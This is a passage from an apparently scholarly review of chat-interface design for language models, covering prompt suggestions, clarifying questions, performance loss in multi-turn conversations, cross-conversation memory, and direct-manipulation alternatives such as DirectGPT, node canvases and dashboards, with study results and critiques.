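The simplest remedy for a blank box is to offer suggestions. In 2023 ChatGPT's opening page displayed example prompts, which Subramonyam and colleagues credit with narrowing the capability gap, but they found the examples too general to help people plan. The chocolate writer would learn from "Write an article about a food" that the model writes articles, but she would still have to work out that she should specify the readers and the sections. Collections of ready-made prompts are more detailed, but Tankelevitch and colleagues note that they seldom fit a person's situation exactly and that choosing and adapting one takes judgement. In 2023 Nielsen preferred a hybrid with buttons for common needs beside the text box, because people can then see what is possible. Support for all these designs comes more from argument than from measured results.

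A form or template goes further by asking for each detail separately. For the chocolate article, it might have fields for the readers, length, sections and sources. This suits a task that many people do in much the same way, but the designer has to know in advance which details matter. *Less Back-and-Forth*, a 2026 comparison, tested structured prompts for summaries, explanations, plans and code. Its authors scored the answers themselves using their own rubric, and one person operated each system, so it provides little evidence of how ordinary users would get on.

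People often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. An interface could offer the chocolate writer three outlines, and she might realise only on seeing the third that she wanted something about farming. Nielsen, in *Intent by Discovery*, recommends galleries of visual styles for the same reason. *Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving*, a paper from 2025, tested a version of this idea for chatbot designers, using software that simulated conversations so that they could see how a chatbot would behave before they revised its instructions. The 12 participants noticed more patterns in the chatbot's behaviour this way and wrote better prompts. Kuo, Liu and colleagues have built a related tool that generates concrete situations so that communities on the chat platform Discord can discuss how their bot should respond. These tools help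 with the intentionality gap by giving people something definite to react to. A possible drawback is that people who choose from the options offered may not think of others.

Software can also repair the request after the user has written it. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite each medical question before another model answered it, for example by turning "3 HIV medicines" into "three-drug antiretroviral regimen". Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points for every style of prompt, and the gap between the low-literacy and expert versions halved, from 1.0 to 0.5 points. The benefit is small because the original gap was small. Rewriting can also change the meaning of an ambiguous request without the user noticing. Nielsen proposes in *Aided Prompt Understanding* that the interface show how the model interpreted each part of a prompt, which would at least let users catch a misreading.

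### Clarifying questions

A clarifying question asks the user for a missing detail before the model answers. "Is the article for schoolchildren or for adults?" takes a second to answer and alerts the writer to a decision she didn't know she had to make. In *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen describes the best clarifying question as "the smallest intervention that prevents the largest mistake". Developers can add the feature with standing instructions alone. *DiscoverLLM*, a paper from 2026, includes instructions for an assistant to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions, and to offer multiple-choice answers to reduce typing. OpenAI's deep research feature and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents both support such questions.

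An assistant's questions can improve its answer, but they also affect how carefully people read it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each decision came with three firm requirements, and each participant received one sound answer and two that broke a requirement. One requirement for the smart lock was installation within a week, and the matching question was whether the participant would install it or have someone else do it. Participants could find every mistake by comparing the answer with the written brief.

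People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the answers they received, asked for fewer changes and accepted more answers unchanged, including ones with mistakes. Some of this is reasonable, because the answers fitted their preferences better and needed fewer changes. But these people were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered than in other parts, even though all the answers respected their stated preferences. For example, someone who has just said that she wants a professional installer, and gets one, is apparently less likely to notice that he can't come for two weeks.

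Zheng and colleagues explain this by comparison with human conversation, where people take a question and its answer as evidence that they understand each other well enough to go on. A user may treat a model's question as the same kind of evidence, even for details the question didn't cover. Users' general trust in the assistant didn't change in this experiment, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. Asking about their habits might not have revealed it either, since 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI.

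The experiment fixed the number of mistakes in advance, so it cannot show whether clarifying questions do more good than harm. Suppose that without questions, 20 of 100 answers are unsuitable and users catch half of them, missing 10. If questions reduce the unsuitable answers to 10 and users catch only 3, they miss 7, so the questions have helped. If questions reduce the unsuitable answers only to 16 and users catch 5, they miss 11, so the questions have done harm. An evaluation would have to measure both how many answers are unsuitable and how many of those users catch.

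### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Much of the research on struggling novices used models from 2024 or earlier, and one could reasonably object that newer models work out what people mean. Users seem to expect them to. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share that left the requested action unstated, as when someone pastes in lyrics with "Here's the song" and expects a translation, rose by 14.9 percentage points. The 2025 sample contained slightly more messages from the middle of a conversation, where people can leave more unsaid, but that 4.5-point difference could account for less than a third of this rise. Polite phrases also became less common.

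Šekrst and Karlić conclude that people have learned how much the system can infer. Their data show what users leave out but not whether the model fills it in correctly. However, wording had only a small effect in Jin and colleagues' test, which is consistent with that conclusion. The language gap has probably narrowed a good deal, at least for questions with a definite answer.

Inference works less well for facts that only the user knows. A model can infer from "encyclopedia article" that the tone should be neutral, but not that the readers are ten years old or that the editor wants no brand names. Missing details matter more when a model acts on the request. Nielsen's example is "Plan my Chicago trip", which leaves out the budget, the meetings that can't move and whether the agent may buy the tickets. He expects future systems to fill them in from calendars, past habits and what is on the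 screen, and to propose a request that the user only has to confirm.

That would spare people much of the writing, but they would still have to check whether the proposal and the result were what they wanted. Better inference may even make them less careful, if Zheng and colleagues' participants checked less because they felt understood. Some of those participants accepted answers that broke a requirement, even though they had all the requirements in writing.

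## The scrolling conversation: lost requirements, hidden state and memory

People who leave something out of a request usually add it in a later message. The tenant who asked for a one-page letter might read the result and type "put the deposit back", then "and don't sound so angry". Chat makes this easy because she doesn't have to state everything she wants at once. But language models do much worse when requirements are spread over several messages than when the same requirements come in one.

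### What the model receives at each turn

With every new message, the software resends the earlier turns, including the model's own replies. When the model writes the third version of the letter, its input still contains the first shortened version, which lacks the deposit sentence. The input also contains any guesses the model made in its earlier replies. If the first reply addressed the landlord as a company, that detail is resent with every later message, alongside the facts she supplied.

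Hidden instructions and lost early turns make the transcript on her screen a poor guide to what the model is working from. Even text that is still in the context window may have little effect on the reply. Frank and Lund (2025), in *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25*, point out that users of ordinary chat interfaces cannot hide irrelevant parts of a conversation from the model or reorder its messages. A long detour about tenancy law stays in the input even if it has nothing to do with the letter.

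### The same task in one message and in several

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when users give requirements gradually. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces that together held the same information. One was a school maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Separate messages then mention his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. The right answer is five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours, and that answer will already be in the transcript when the user adds the last fact.

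A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces of the instruction and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation and rewording it slightly. The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and commands for other programs, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. For comparison, the models also received everything in one message, either as the original instruction or as a bulleted list of the pieces. The researchers ran every instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

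With the list, models kept 95% of their original score on average, so the rewording did little damage. When the pieces came one at a time, every model did worse on every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models then available, fell from 98% to 36% on commands for other programs and from 97% to 68% on Python functions. Its score for table captions fell less, from 55 to 46 on a 100-point scale. The scoring favoured the longer conversations because a model got credit for the best answer it gave at any point, while in a single-message test it had only one try, according to Laban and colleagues' 2026 conference version.

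The average drop was 39% in relative terms, so a model that scores 90 with the complete instruction would score about 55. A diagram in the 2025 preprint gives 35%, but 39% is correct because the models in the results table kept an average of 61% of their scores. The conference version of the diagram also gives 39%.

In smaller experiments, two messages were enough to produce the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Reducing the randomness in the models' output made single-message answers much more consistent but helped little in conversation. Splitting a document into two-sentence messages caused no clear loss in translation, since a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones. The risk is greatest where each new requirement can change the whole answer, as in the tenant's letter.

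The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The award committee discussed the paper's use of dated models but considered its conclusions still relevant to the newest ones (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

### Less able, or less consistent?

A lower average can mean that a model has become unable to do some tasks, or that it does the same tasks right on some runs and wrong on others. Laban and colleagues separate these with two measures, which they calculate for each instruction from its ten runs and then average:

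aptitude = the 90th-percentile score

unreliability = the 90th-percentile score − the 10th-percentile score

They illustrate the difference with ten imaginary tasks, each run ten times.

| Requirements given | Results | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Nine tasks always right, one always wrong | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces, less able | Six always right, four always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
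| In pieces, less consistent | Six right 7 times in ten, three right 6 times, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| In pieces, some of both | Three always right, five right 6 times in ten, two never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

(The paper prints 60 for the last unreliability figure, but its own formula gives 50.)

The actual results most resembled the bottom row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, a good run and a bad run ended about 50 points apart, so a user whose conversation goes badly can't conclude that the task is beyond the model.

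The split between aptitude and reliability is cruder than it sounds. On a task with only right and wrong answers, a model that succeeds in two of ten runs has an aptitude of 100 if percentiles are calculated in the usual way. A model that fell from ten successes to two would therefore appear to have lost reliability but no aptitude. A user who gets the wrong answer four times out of five would be unlikely to call that model able but inconsistent.

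Models seem to go wrong partly by building on their early attempts. In the maths and Python tasks, they averaged 31% when they offered a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when they waited until the last fifth. They may have waited on different problems from the ones they answered early, so this doesn't prove that waiting helps. Correct Python programs were also 27% longer when they came out of a conversation, as if the model had patched an old answer instead of starting again. Models also neglected the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, but only 8% each were to documents from the second and third turns. The two models that wrote out extended reasoning before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

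### Disagreement about the cause

Laban and colleagues treat the problem as a weakness in the models. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead blame a mismatch between what users say and what models take them to mean. They argue that because developers train models to be helpful, a model offers a provisional answer instead of asking question after question. It then mistakes the user's next remark for approval of that answer when the user was correcting it.

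Their remedy is to have a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which goes to the model doing the task. The second model follows a few rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, GPT-5.2 scored about 91% with complete instructions and 48.5% in conversation. Rewriting raised the conversation score to 72.6%, recovering a little over half the loss. (The paper prints 92.7% for the score with complete instructions, but the four task scores average 91%.)

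This only partly supports their diagnosis. Liu and colleagues claim that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem, because the user has left information out. That is true halfway through a conversation, but by the end of these tests the user had supplied everything, and the rewriting model worked from the same transcript. It was told to take facts only from the user and ignore the other model's replies, which suggests that those replies were part of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also counts against the claim, because extra training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on school maths problems, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task with little adaptation.

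A more direct test is to remove the model's earlier replies. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) first repeated the comparison on the same six tasks, scoring only the final answer. All five of their models still did worse in conversation, losing from 14 points (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna) to 22 (the small open model Qwen3-14B). The researchers then replaced every earlier reply in the finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again.

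The average score rose by only 2.7 points because large gains and losses mostly offset each other. Scores rose by 22 points for commands to other programs and fell by 13 points for Python functions. Of the conversations that had ended in a wrong answer, 51% now ended in a right one, while 15% of the successful ones now failed. Some answers would have changed on any rerun, but in a check on 40 selected Qwen3-14B conversations, removing the model's earlier replies raised scores by 36 points more than simply rerunning the last turn. Earlier replies can evidently mislead a model, but they can also contain work it needs, such as a half-finished program, so software that deleted them all would improve some answers and worsen others.

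### Searches and medical questions

Many chat products search for documents before answering, but answers can still be worse when a user spreads a question over several messages. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 factual questions into conversational clues and tested ten models with seven search methods. Scores were 11.7% lower on average than with the full question, even when the software searched on everything the user had said so far. When it searched only on the latest message, they were 16.3% lower. Runs also became 47% less consistent.

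Most of this loss, unlike the loss in Laban and colleagues' experiment, came from putting the question into conversational language, which made the searches find worse documents. Averaged over the seven methods, this change lowered scores by 5.8 points. Spreading the clues over several turns then raised them by 0.6 points, since each turn brought another search and another chance to find the right document. The models still had trouble combining what they found. When the searches found all the necessary documents for both versions of a question, the conversational version scored 11.6 points lower.

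Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, so a model can keep nearly all its single-message performance in conversation, at least on short factual questions. However, its results varied almost twice as much from run to run. Gemma ranked only fifth on complete questions, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which ranked first, lost 5.4 points in conversation. Buyers who compare models only on single questions would not see how much performance each one loses in conversation.

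All these experiments used artificial conversations, but Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, used real ones from a Reddit forum where patients ask verified medical professionals questions. They gave five models the patients' questions from 238 threads, in order, and had GPT-4o grade each reply against the physician's. GPT-5's score fell from 75 out of 100 on the first question to 59 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72 to 47. Errors also came in clusters, with GPT-5 giving a wrong answer 39% of the time after another wrong answer but only 6% after a fully correct one.

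Munnangi and Savage tested whether one mistake leads to the next by replacing the model's earlier answers with the physician's. Claude Haiku's score on the third question rose by about 4 points, but GPT-5's fell by another 9. They conclude that follow-up questions are mostly just harder. Some patients' cases are presumably harder throughout, which would also make errors cluster. Whatever the cause, someone asking about a rash should treat a good first answer as only weak evidence that the third will be good. But the cause does affect the remedy, since starting a new chat won't make a hard question easier.

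### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Laban and colleagues checked 200 of their conversations by hand and found few errors by the simulated user. This shows that the simulator followed its instructions, but it doesn't show whether real people would behave the same way. They believe real conversations go even worse, because their simulated user eventually supplies every requirement and never gives up or wanders off the subject.

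Comparisons with real people give this some support. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same set of 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style, and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found both similarities and significant differences in a controlled comparison. According to *SimulatorArena* (2025), no benchmark had systematically tested, as of October 2025, whether simulated users can replace people in evaluations.

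The simulation may be too pessimistic in one respect. Liu and colleagues note that the simulated user doesn't correct the model's wrong assumptions. A real person who read that Jay would need three hours might well reply "no, they melt". People can also say several things in one message, though they often leave something out. Laban and colleagues report that ChatBench users, who had the complete question in front of them, passed on all of it only 34% of the time.

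Experiments by several research groups show that many models handle gradually revealed requirements badly, but the share of right answers that ordinary users lose may not be 39%.

### Restarting, editing and branching

When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise starting a new one with all the requirements in a single message. Their results for GPT-4o on the four tasks with right and wrong answers show why this should work better than repeating the requirements in the old conversation.

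| How the user gave the requirements | GPT-4o's average score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction, one message | 93.0% |
| List of all the pieces, one message | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn, then a final message restating them all | 76.6% |
| One piece per turn, each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn | 59.1% |

In the second and third rows, the last message contains the complete list of requirements. In the third row, the model also has the old conversation, and it scores 14 points lower than in the second.

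To save typing, the user can ask the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and paste the result into a new chat. The result is worth reading first, because the 90.9% comes from an accurate list of what the user said, while a model's summary may include its own guesses or leave out a requirement. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a plain summary of each conversation, it scored 54.7%, barely above the 53.6% without one. The tenant should check that the deposit is on the list and attach her original letter instead of the model's last version.

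Editing an earlier message is a less drastic way to get rid of a bad reply. She could go back to her first request and add "keep the sentence about the deposit", so that the model never receives the faulty letter. Frank and Lund report that chat interfaces typically erase everything after the edited message, including anything useful. Branching avoids this by copying the conversation up to a chosen point and letting the user continue from there without changing the original. She could then try a polite and a firm version of the letter without either affecting the other.

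Evidence for editing and branching is indirect. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time with "Acknowledged". In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final result. Most individual replacements made no difference, though, and 11% made the result worse. How recent a reply was barely predicted whether replacing it would help. A user may do better than this trial and error because she can see which letter first dropped the deposit, and branching lets her go back if the new version is worse.

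Frank and Lund's own contribution was an hour-long workshop at a research software conference, where small groups had 15 minutes to draw better interfaces. The proposals included branching and more control over what the model receives. They are useful evidence of what experienced users want, but nobody measured whether the designs helped users get more done.

### Requirement lists, pinned material and context indicators

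An interface could make restarting unnecessary by keeping a short list of agreed requirements beside the conversation. The tenant's list might be "one page, mention the deposit, polite". The software would send the current list with every message, and she could correct it as soon as an item was missing or wrong. Liu and colleagues' rewriting model does something similar, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 73.9%. But the simulated users never saw the rewritten request, so the study didn't test whether people would catch mistakes in it. They might read the letter less carefully because the list looked right, as happened with clarifying questions.

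The software would also have to choose which old replies to keep. In the GPT-4o results, repeating all the requirements at every turn while leaving the model's earlier attempts in place recovered only 6 of the 34 points lost. Handa and Azad had more success restating earlier turns, but doing so closed the gap completely only for search methods that first pick out the names and key terms in a question.

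Pinning keeps a chosen message or file in the model's input however long the conversation becomes. The project workspaces that Frank and Lund describe automatically add files to the context in this way. Pinning would keep the tenant's original letter in the context window, and could help with the neglect of middle turns if the software placed the letter near the end of the input. It would help less with mistakes that aren't caused by forgetting. When Liu and colleagues added Mem0, a system that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later, GPT-4o-mini's score rose by only 3 points.

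A context indicator shows how full the window is and, ideally, which turns the software has dropped or summarised. The tenant could then see when the model no longer has her first message. However, the indicator can't show whether the model is making good use of what remains. Most of Laban and colleagues' conversations were short enough to fit easily into a modern context window, so the indicator would have shown a nearly empty window while scores fell by a third or more.

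Highlighting the passages that influence the model's answer would be more informative if it could be done accurately. The highlighting could be based on attention, a set of numbers inside the model that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation, but attention alone could mislead users about what influenced the answer. When Li and colleagues examined Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention on an earlier reply did not distinguish replies whose removal improved the answer from those whose removal made no difference.

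### Memory across conversations

Many chat products also carry information from one conversation to another. The software saves notes such as "rents a flat in Leeds" and adds them to the model's input later, or searches old conversations for relevant passages. Account-wide preferences, such as a request for short answers, work in much the same way. This saves people from repeating themselves, but it makes starting a new chat, the main remedy for a conversation gone wrong, less effective. If the software has wrongly saved that the tenant's landlord is a company, the new chat will contain the same mistake.

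She can fix this only if she can find it. At a minimum, she needs a list of saved notes that she can edit and delete. The list is more useful if each note links to the conversation it came from. A marker on replies that drew on memory would alert her to a wrong note when it matters, since few people will check a settings page before writing to their landlord. She also needs a way to start a conversation with memory off, both to start afresh and to check whether memory is causing the problem.

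The argument for these controls is based more on how the software works than on trials with users. The controls are harder to provide when the software searches old conversations than when it saves notes, because there may be no single note to correct. The tenant would then have to delete or exclude every conversation that contains the mistake.

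## Changing the object itself instead of describing the change

A tenant who finds a wrong note in a chatbot's memory list can correct it directly, without explaining the mistake to the model. Changing a paragraph she dislikes in her letter is harder, because she usually has to tell the model which paragraph she means, what to do with it and what to leave alone.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term direct manipulation in the early 1980s, for programs that seemed to delight their users. Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2023), in *DirectGPT*, list three properties that he found in them:

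- The object of interest stays in view, ideally in its final form.
- The user acts on it physically or presses labelled buttons, instead of writing commands in a complex syntax.
- Operations are quick, incremental and reversible, and their effect is visible at once.

*Designing Effective LLM-Assisted Interfaces for Curriculum Development* (Faraji, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth property, that users can recognise the available actions instead of having to learn them. An ordinary chat has few of these properties. The letter scrolls out of view, each new version appears below the old one, and there is no undo button.

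### One edit, two ways

Suppose the letter has four paragraphs and the third sounds angry. In a chat, the tenant might ask the model to make the third more formal and leave the others exactly as they are. The model then writes out all four again, and she has to compare the two letters to check that only the third changed.

With DirectGPT, a prototype that Masson and colleagues built on top of ChatGPT's model, she would highlight the third paragraph and type "more formal". The software sends the model the letter with a blank where that paragraph was, and asks it to rewrite only the missing part. It then puts the reply into the gap, so the other three paragraphs cannot change. The new paragraph may still be wrong, or contradict the fourth, but she has one paragraph to check instead of four.

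Shapes are often harder to describe than paragraphs. Participants in the DirectGPT study edited a smiley face with black circles for its eyes and nose. When some typed "remove the nose" in a chat, the model often removed the eyes as well. In DirectGPT, they could click the nose and type "remove".

Some edits involve several objects. To add a stem to a flower, the user can type "draw a black line from here to there", then drag a petal onto the word "here" and a point on the picture onto "there". Every shape in the drawing's code already has an identifier, and the software puts the petal's identifier and the point's coordinates into the prompt. For text, it sends the whole passage with labelled markers around the words the user dragged. This shows the model which objects the user means, but the model may still change anything else in the passage or drawing.

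DirectGPT also turns each prompt into a button. After replacing one word by typing "synonym", the user can press the "synonym" button and click on other words. An undo button reverses the last operation.

Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Space*, interviewed eight experienced chatbot users and found a clear demand for local edits. Six were frustrated that they had to either accept an answer as it was or regenerate all of it, and seven edited answers by hand instead of asking for revisions. One was afraid to request changes to a text that was 90% right. Another wondered how to be sure that a selection tool wasn't also changing the surrounding text. When a user selects text, DirectGPT prevents changes outside the selection, but users cannot see how it works, so a preview that marks the differences would still be useful.

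### What the early experiments measured

Masson and colleagues tested DirectGPT with 12 people who could program and had used ChatGPT. Each person did 24 short editing tasks on text, code and drawings, half in DirectGPT and half in a replica of ChatGPT. Both interfaces used gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old.

| Average per task | ChatGPT replica | DirectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 min 57 s | 56 s |
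| Number of prompts | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Words per prompt | 20 | 6 |
| Share of tasks that reached the three-minute limit | 35% | 8% |
| Own rating of closeness to the target, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

DirectGPT also saved time because the model had less text to generate, but people were still twice as fast when the researchers excluded waiting time. The 25% increase in success that the paper reports matches the rise in participants' own ratings, so it is not an independent measure.

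Participants rated the two interfaces almost equally for code. They explained that they could refer to a piece of code precisely, for example as "the first inner loop", but found places in a long text or a drawing hard to describe. Selecting therefore seems to help most when the parts of an object have no obvious names.

The tasks suited DirectGPT, since three in four were local edits and the participants could see the target. A current model would probably also leave the smiley's eyes alone more often. But people may still want to point, even with better models. Masson and colleagues cite older experiments in which a hidden person played the computer, and participants still preferred pointing and speaking together to either alone.

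The benefits were less consistent when Faraji and colleagues had 20 educators create course outlines. The educators used a replica of ChatGPT and two interfaces that kept the outline in view as an editable table. One interface had buttons for common tasks, which the researchers chose with advice from experts. The other let people write their own commands, save them for later and drag topics onto them, much as in DirectGPT.

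| | Buttons | Own commands | ChatGPT replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 1 to 7 (lower is better) | 2.25 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 87 | 71 | 69 |

Only the interface with buttons was significantly better than chat. One likely reason is that a button saves the user from writing a prompt, while dragging a topic onto a command still requires someone to write the command. The participants also differed from those in the DirectGPT study, and the work differed because an educator inventing a course has no finished target to copy. Both measures are ratings, so they do not show whether the buttons led to better courses.

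### Documents, canvases and sliders

Several later designs keep the model's output in view. The panels that Anthropic and OpenAI added beside the chat in 2024 do this for documents and programs, but a panel alone provides only the first of Shneiderman's properties. *The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026) describes Claude's panel as a display that the user can change only by returning to the chat. In the prototype by Amin and colleagues, the user can instead select text, use a toolbar to shorten, expand or rephrase it, and preview the change before accepting it. *Componentization* (2025) proposes splitting an answer into parts that the user can edit separately, but it reports only preliminary observations from a small study.

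A node canvas replaces the scrolling conversation with boxes on a large surface, joined by lines that show which result came from which. *VisCanvas* (Ueno, Danzy and colleagues, 2026) presents one for making charts. When a new chart builds on earlier ones, the software sends the model those earlier charts instead of a chat history. Unlike a chat transcript, the lines on the screen are therefore a good guide to what the model is working from.

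Twenty computer-science students explored data on this canvas and in a chat version with the same suggestions and chart-editing tools. In chat, 8 of the 20 followed a single line of charts, but only one did so on the canvas. The students rated the canvas significantly higher for pursuing several directions at once, and reported about the same workload with both. They made about as many charts in chat as on the canvas, and looked at about as many combinations of variables. The canvas changed how people arranged their exploration, but there is no evidence that it helped them discover more. Fourteen of the 20 preferred the canvas for open-ended exploration, but for answering a specific question, 10 preferred chat and 8 preferred the canvas.

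Amin and colleagues let people switch between a chat and a canvas view of the same conversation. Over five days, 24 people used the system for their own work. Chat accounted for 47% of the recorded actions and the canvas for 28%. Participants typically wrote in the chat and used the canvas to find earlier ideas or compare alternatives. One participant stuck to the chat out of habit and never used the canvas, and another couldn't tell which parts of the conversation a branch had inherited. The study had no comparison group, so the good usability ratings don't show that the canvas improved on chat.

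Controls for tone or length apply the same idea to qualities the user can't select with a mouse. If the tenant asks for a letter that is "polite but firm", a slider for firmness would let her try several versions without finding new words for each. *DimSteer* (2026) discovers possible style controls automatically. It describes an earlier system, Malleable Prompting, that turns preferences the user has already typed into sliders, switches and menus. A slider is useful only if it controls the quality the user cares about, and the tenant may be bothered by something other than firmness, such as a sentence that sounds like a threat.

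Visible controls may also teach people what to ask for, as *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) hypothesizes in a study of a map editor. Participants who used the editor first often used its terms, such as layer types and classification methods, when they later prompted a coding assistant. Combining the controls with prompts also confused one participant, who didn't know what the model could see or which part of the screen would receive a prompt.

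### Why a persistent display can help

Working memory is the small store in which people hold information while they use it. In an influential estimate, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put its limit at about four chunks, where a chunk is anything a person treats as one unit, such as a familiar phone number. Someone comparing six charts can look back at each one if they are all on one screen, but has to remember them or keep scrolling if they are spread along a conversation.

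According to cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, people solve a problem better when the information is presented in a form that matches the kind of thinking the task requires, because they don't have to convert it in their heads first. For example, a line chart suits a question about a trend, while a table suits a question about one exact figure. The theory doesn't imply that pictures are always better than words.

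Reddy uses ideas like these to argue that chat is the wrong interface for most data analysis. The keyhole in his title comes from a 1984 paper by David Woods on control-room displays, whose operators could see only a small part of a large body of information at a time. Reddy thinks chat makes this worse because everything moves whenever a message arrives. He also objects that users have to describe visual patterns in words and cannot rearrange results to help themselves think. He expresses the memory problem as a formula:

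O = max(0, m − v − W)

Here O is the overload, m is the number of items the user needs to keep in mind, v is the number visible on the screen, and W is the capacity of working memory, which Reddy sets at four. Suppose an analyst investigating a fall in sales has limited the data to Europe, left out one product and chosen two months to compare, and is weighing two charts and two possible explanations, which makes eight items. If only the latest chart is visible in the chat, O = 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. A sidebar listing her four settings, which Reddy calls a "state rail", would make at least four items visible and reduce the overload to zero.

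He adds a penalty of α(d − 1) for putting d-dimensional information into a line of text, and suggests that the chance of an error is about 1 − e^(−λO). Both α and λ are unknown constants.

Other researchers have measured some of the effects behind this argument, including the limit on working memory. Experiments have also found that describing a face can make people worse at recognising it later. Reddy acknowledges that applying this finding to charts is a guess. The formula, its example values and the two additions are proposals that nobody had tested when he published them in February 2026. He estimates from typing and pointing speeds that 50 operations take about eight minutes in chat and one minute with a mouse. This assumes that the right control exists and that the user knows where to find it.

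The formula also predicts no chance of error when the overload is zero, yet people make mistakes with one number in front of them. Reddy counts the current reply as a single visible item, but a reply can contain a table with every figure the analyst needs. He discusses one finding that goes against his thesis: a chatbot that guided people through statistics did better than conventional statistics software, particularly for novices. He concludes that his criticism applies most strongly to open-ended exploration. The paper helps identify what an interface should keep visible, but it can't predict how many errors a particular interface will cause.

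### Chat against a dashboard

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot based on GPT-4o with a dashboard of charts and filters. Each of 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries used one of the two, with the same factory data behind both, to do three increasingly difficult tasks. The first was to find the day in May when the factory had consumed the most. The second was to choose the two cutting machines that would benefit most from switching off automatically when idle. The third was to assign three specialist crews to three machines of different types, using up to 16 kinds of information.

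| | Easiest task | Middle task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra workload with the dashboard (units of the statistical model) | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Time with chat | 81 s | 209 s | 380 s |
| Time with the dashboard | 118 s | 181 s | 339 s |
| Accuracy with chat | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Accuracy with the dashboard | 86% | 83% | 50% |

Chat users reported less workload on all three tasks. In the original questionnaire scores, the gap was roughly 20 points out of 100 on the easiest task and 11 on the hardest. The paper's results show that this advantage shrank as the tasks became harder, although its discussion says that the advantage disappeared. On the hardest task, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.29 to 1.26 model units, which excludes zero.

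Chat was clearly faster than the dashboard only on the easiest task, by 37 seconds (95% interval 22 to 52). It was slower on the other two, though those differences could be due to chance. Chat users were also 7.7 points more accurate on the easiest task (interval 1.9 to 13.4), but accuracy did not clearly differ on the others. Over all three tasks, accuracy was 75.6% with chat and 73.0% with the dashboard, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

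This is roughly what one would expect if a persistent display becomes more valuable as people have to compare more information, or if dashboards take longer to learn. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the dashboard users had had more practice by the time they reached the hardest one. Cognitive fit doesn't easily explain why chat did better on the easiest task, since finding the highest of a set of daily values should suit a chart.

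Two other details affect how far the results apply. At least 29 of the 64 chat users pasted in some of the task's wording, which ChatBench had blocked as unrealistic. These users were about 59 seconds faster on average than the rest. For the two harder tasks, accuracy means agreement with the researchers' own scoring formula, and they acknowledge that other answers could be reasonable.

The experiment counts against a simple version of Reddy's argument, though it doesn't test his formula directly. Chat users were no more accurate, but they felt less strain even on a task with far more information than anyone can hold in mind, perhaps because the chatbot did some of the searching and combining for them.

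### The case for words

Direct manipulation works only for actions the interface provides. Faraji and colleagues' buttons covered common jobs in course design, but a teacher still needs a text box to ask for an outline rewritten for pupils who missed a term. Words also suit changes to a whole class of objects, as Hutchins and colleagues argued in 1985. Participants in the DirectGPT study stopped selecting and typed instead when a task affected the whole text or drawing.

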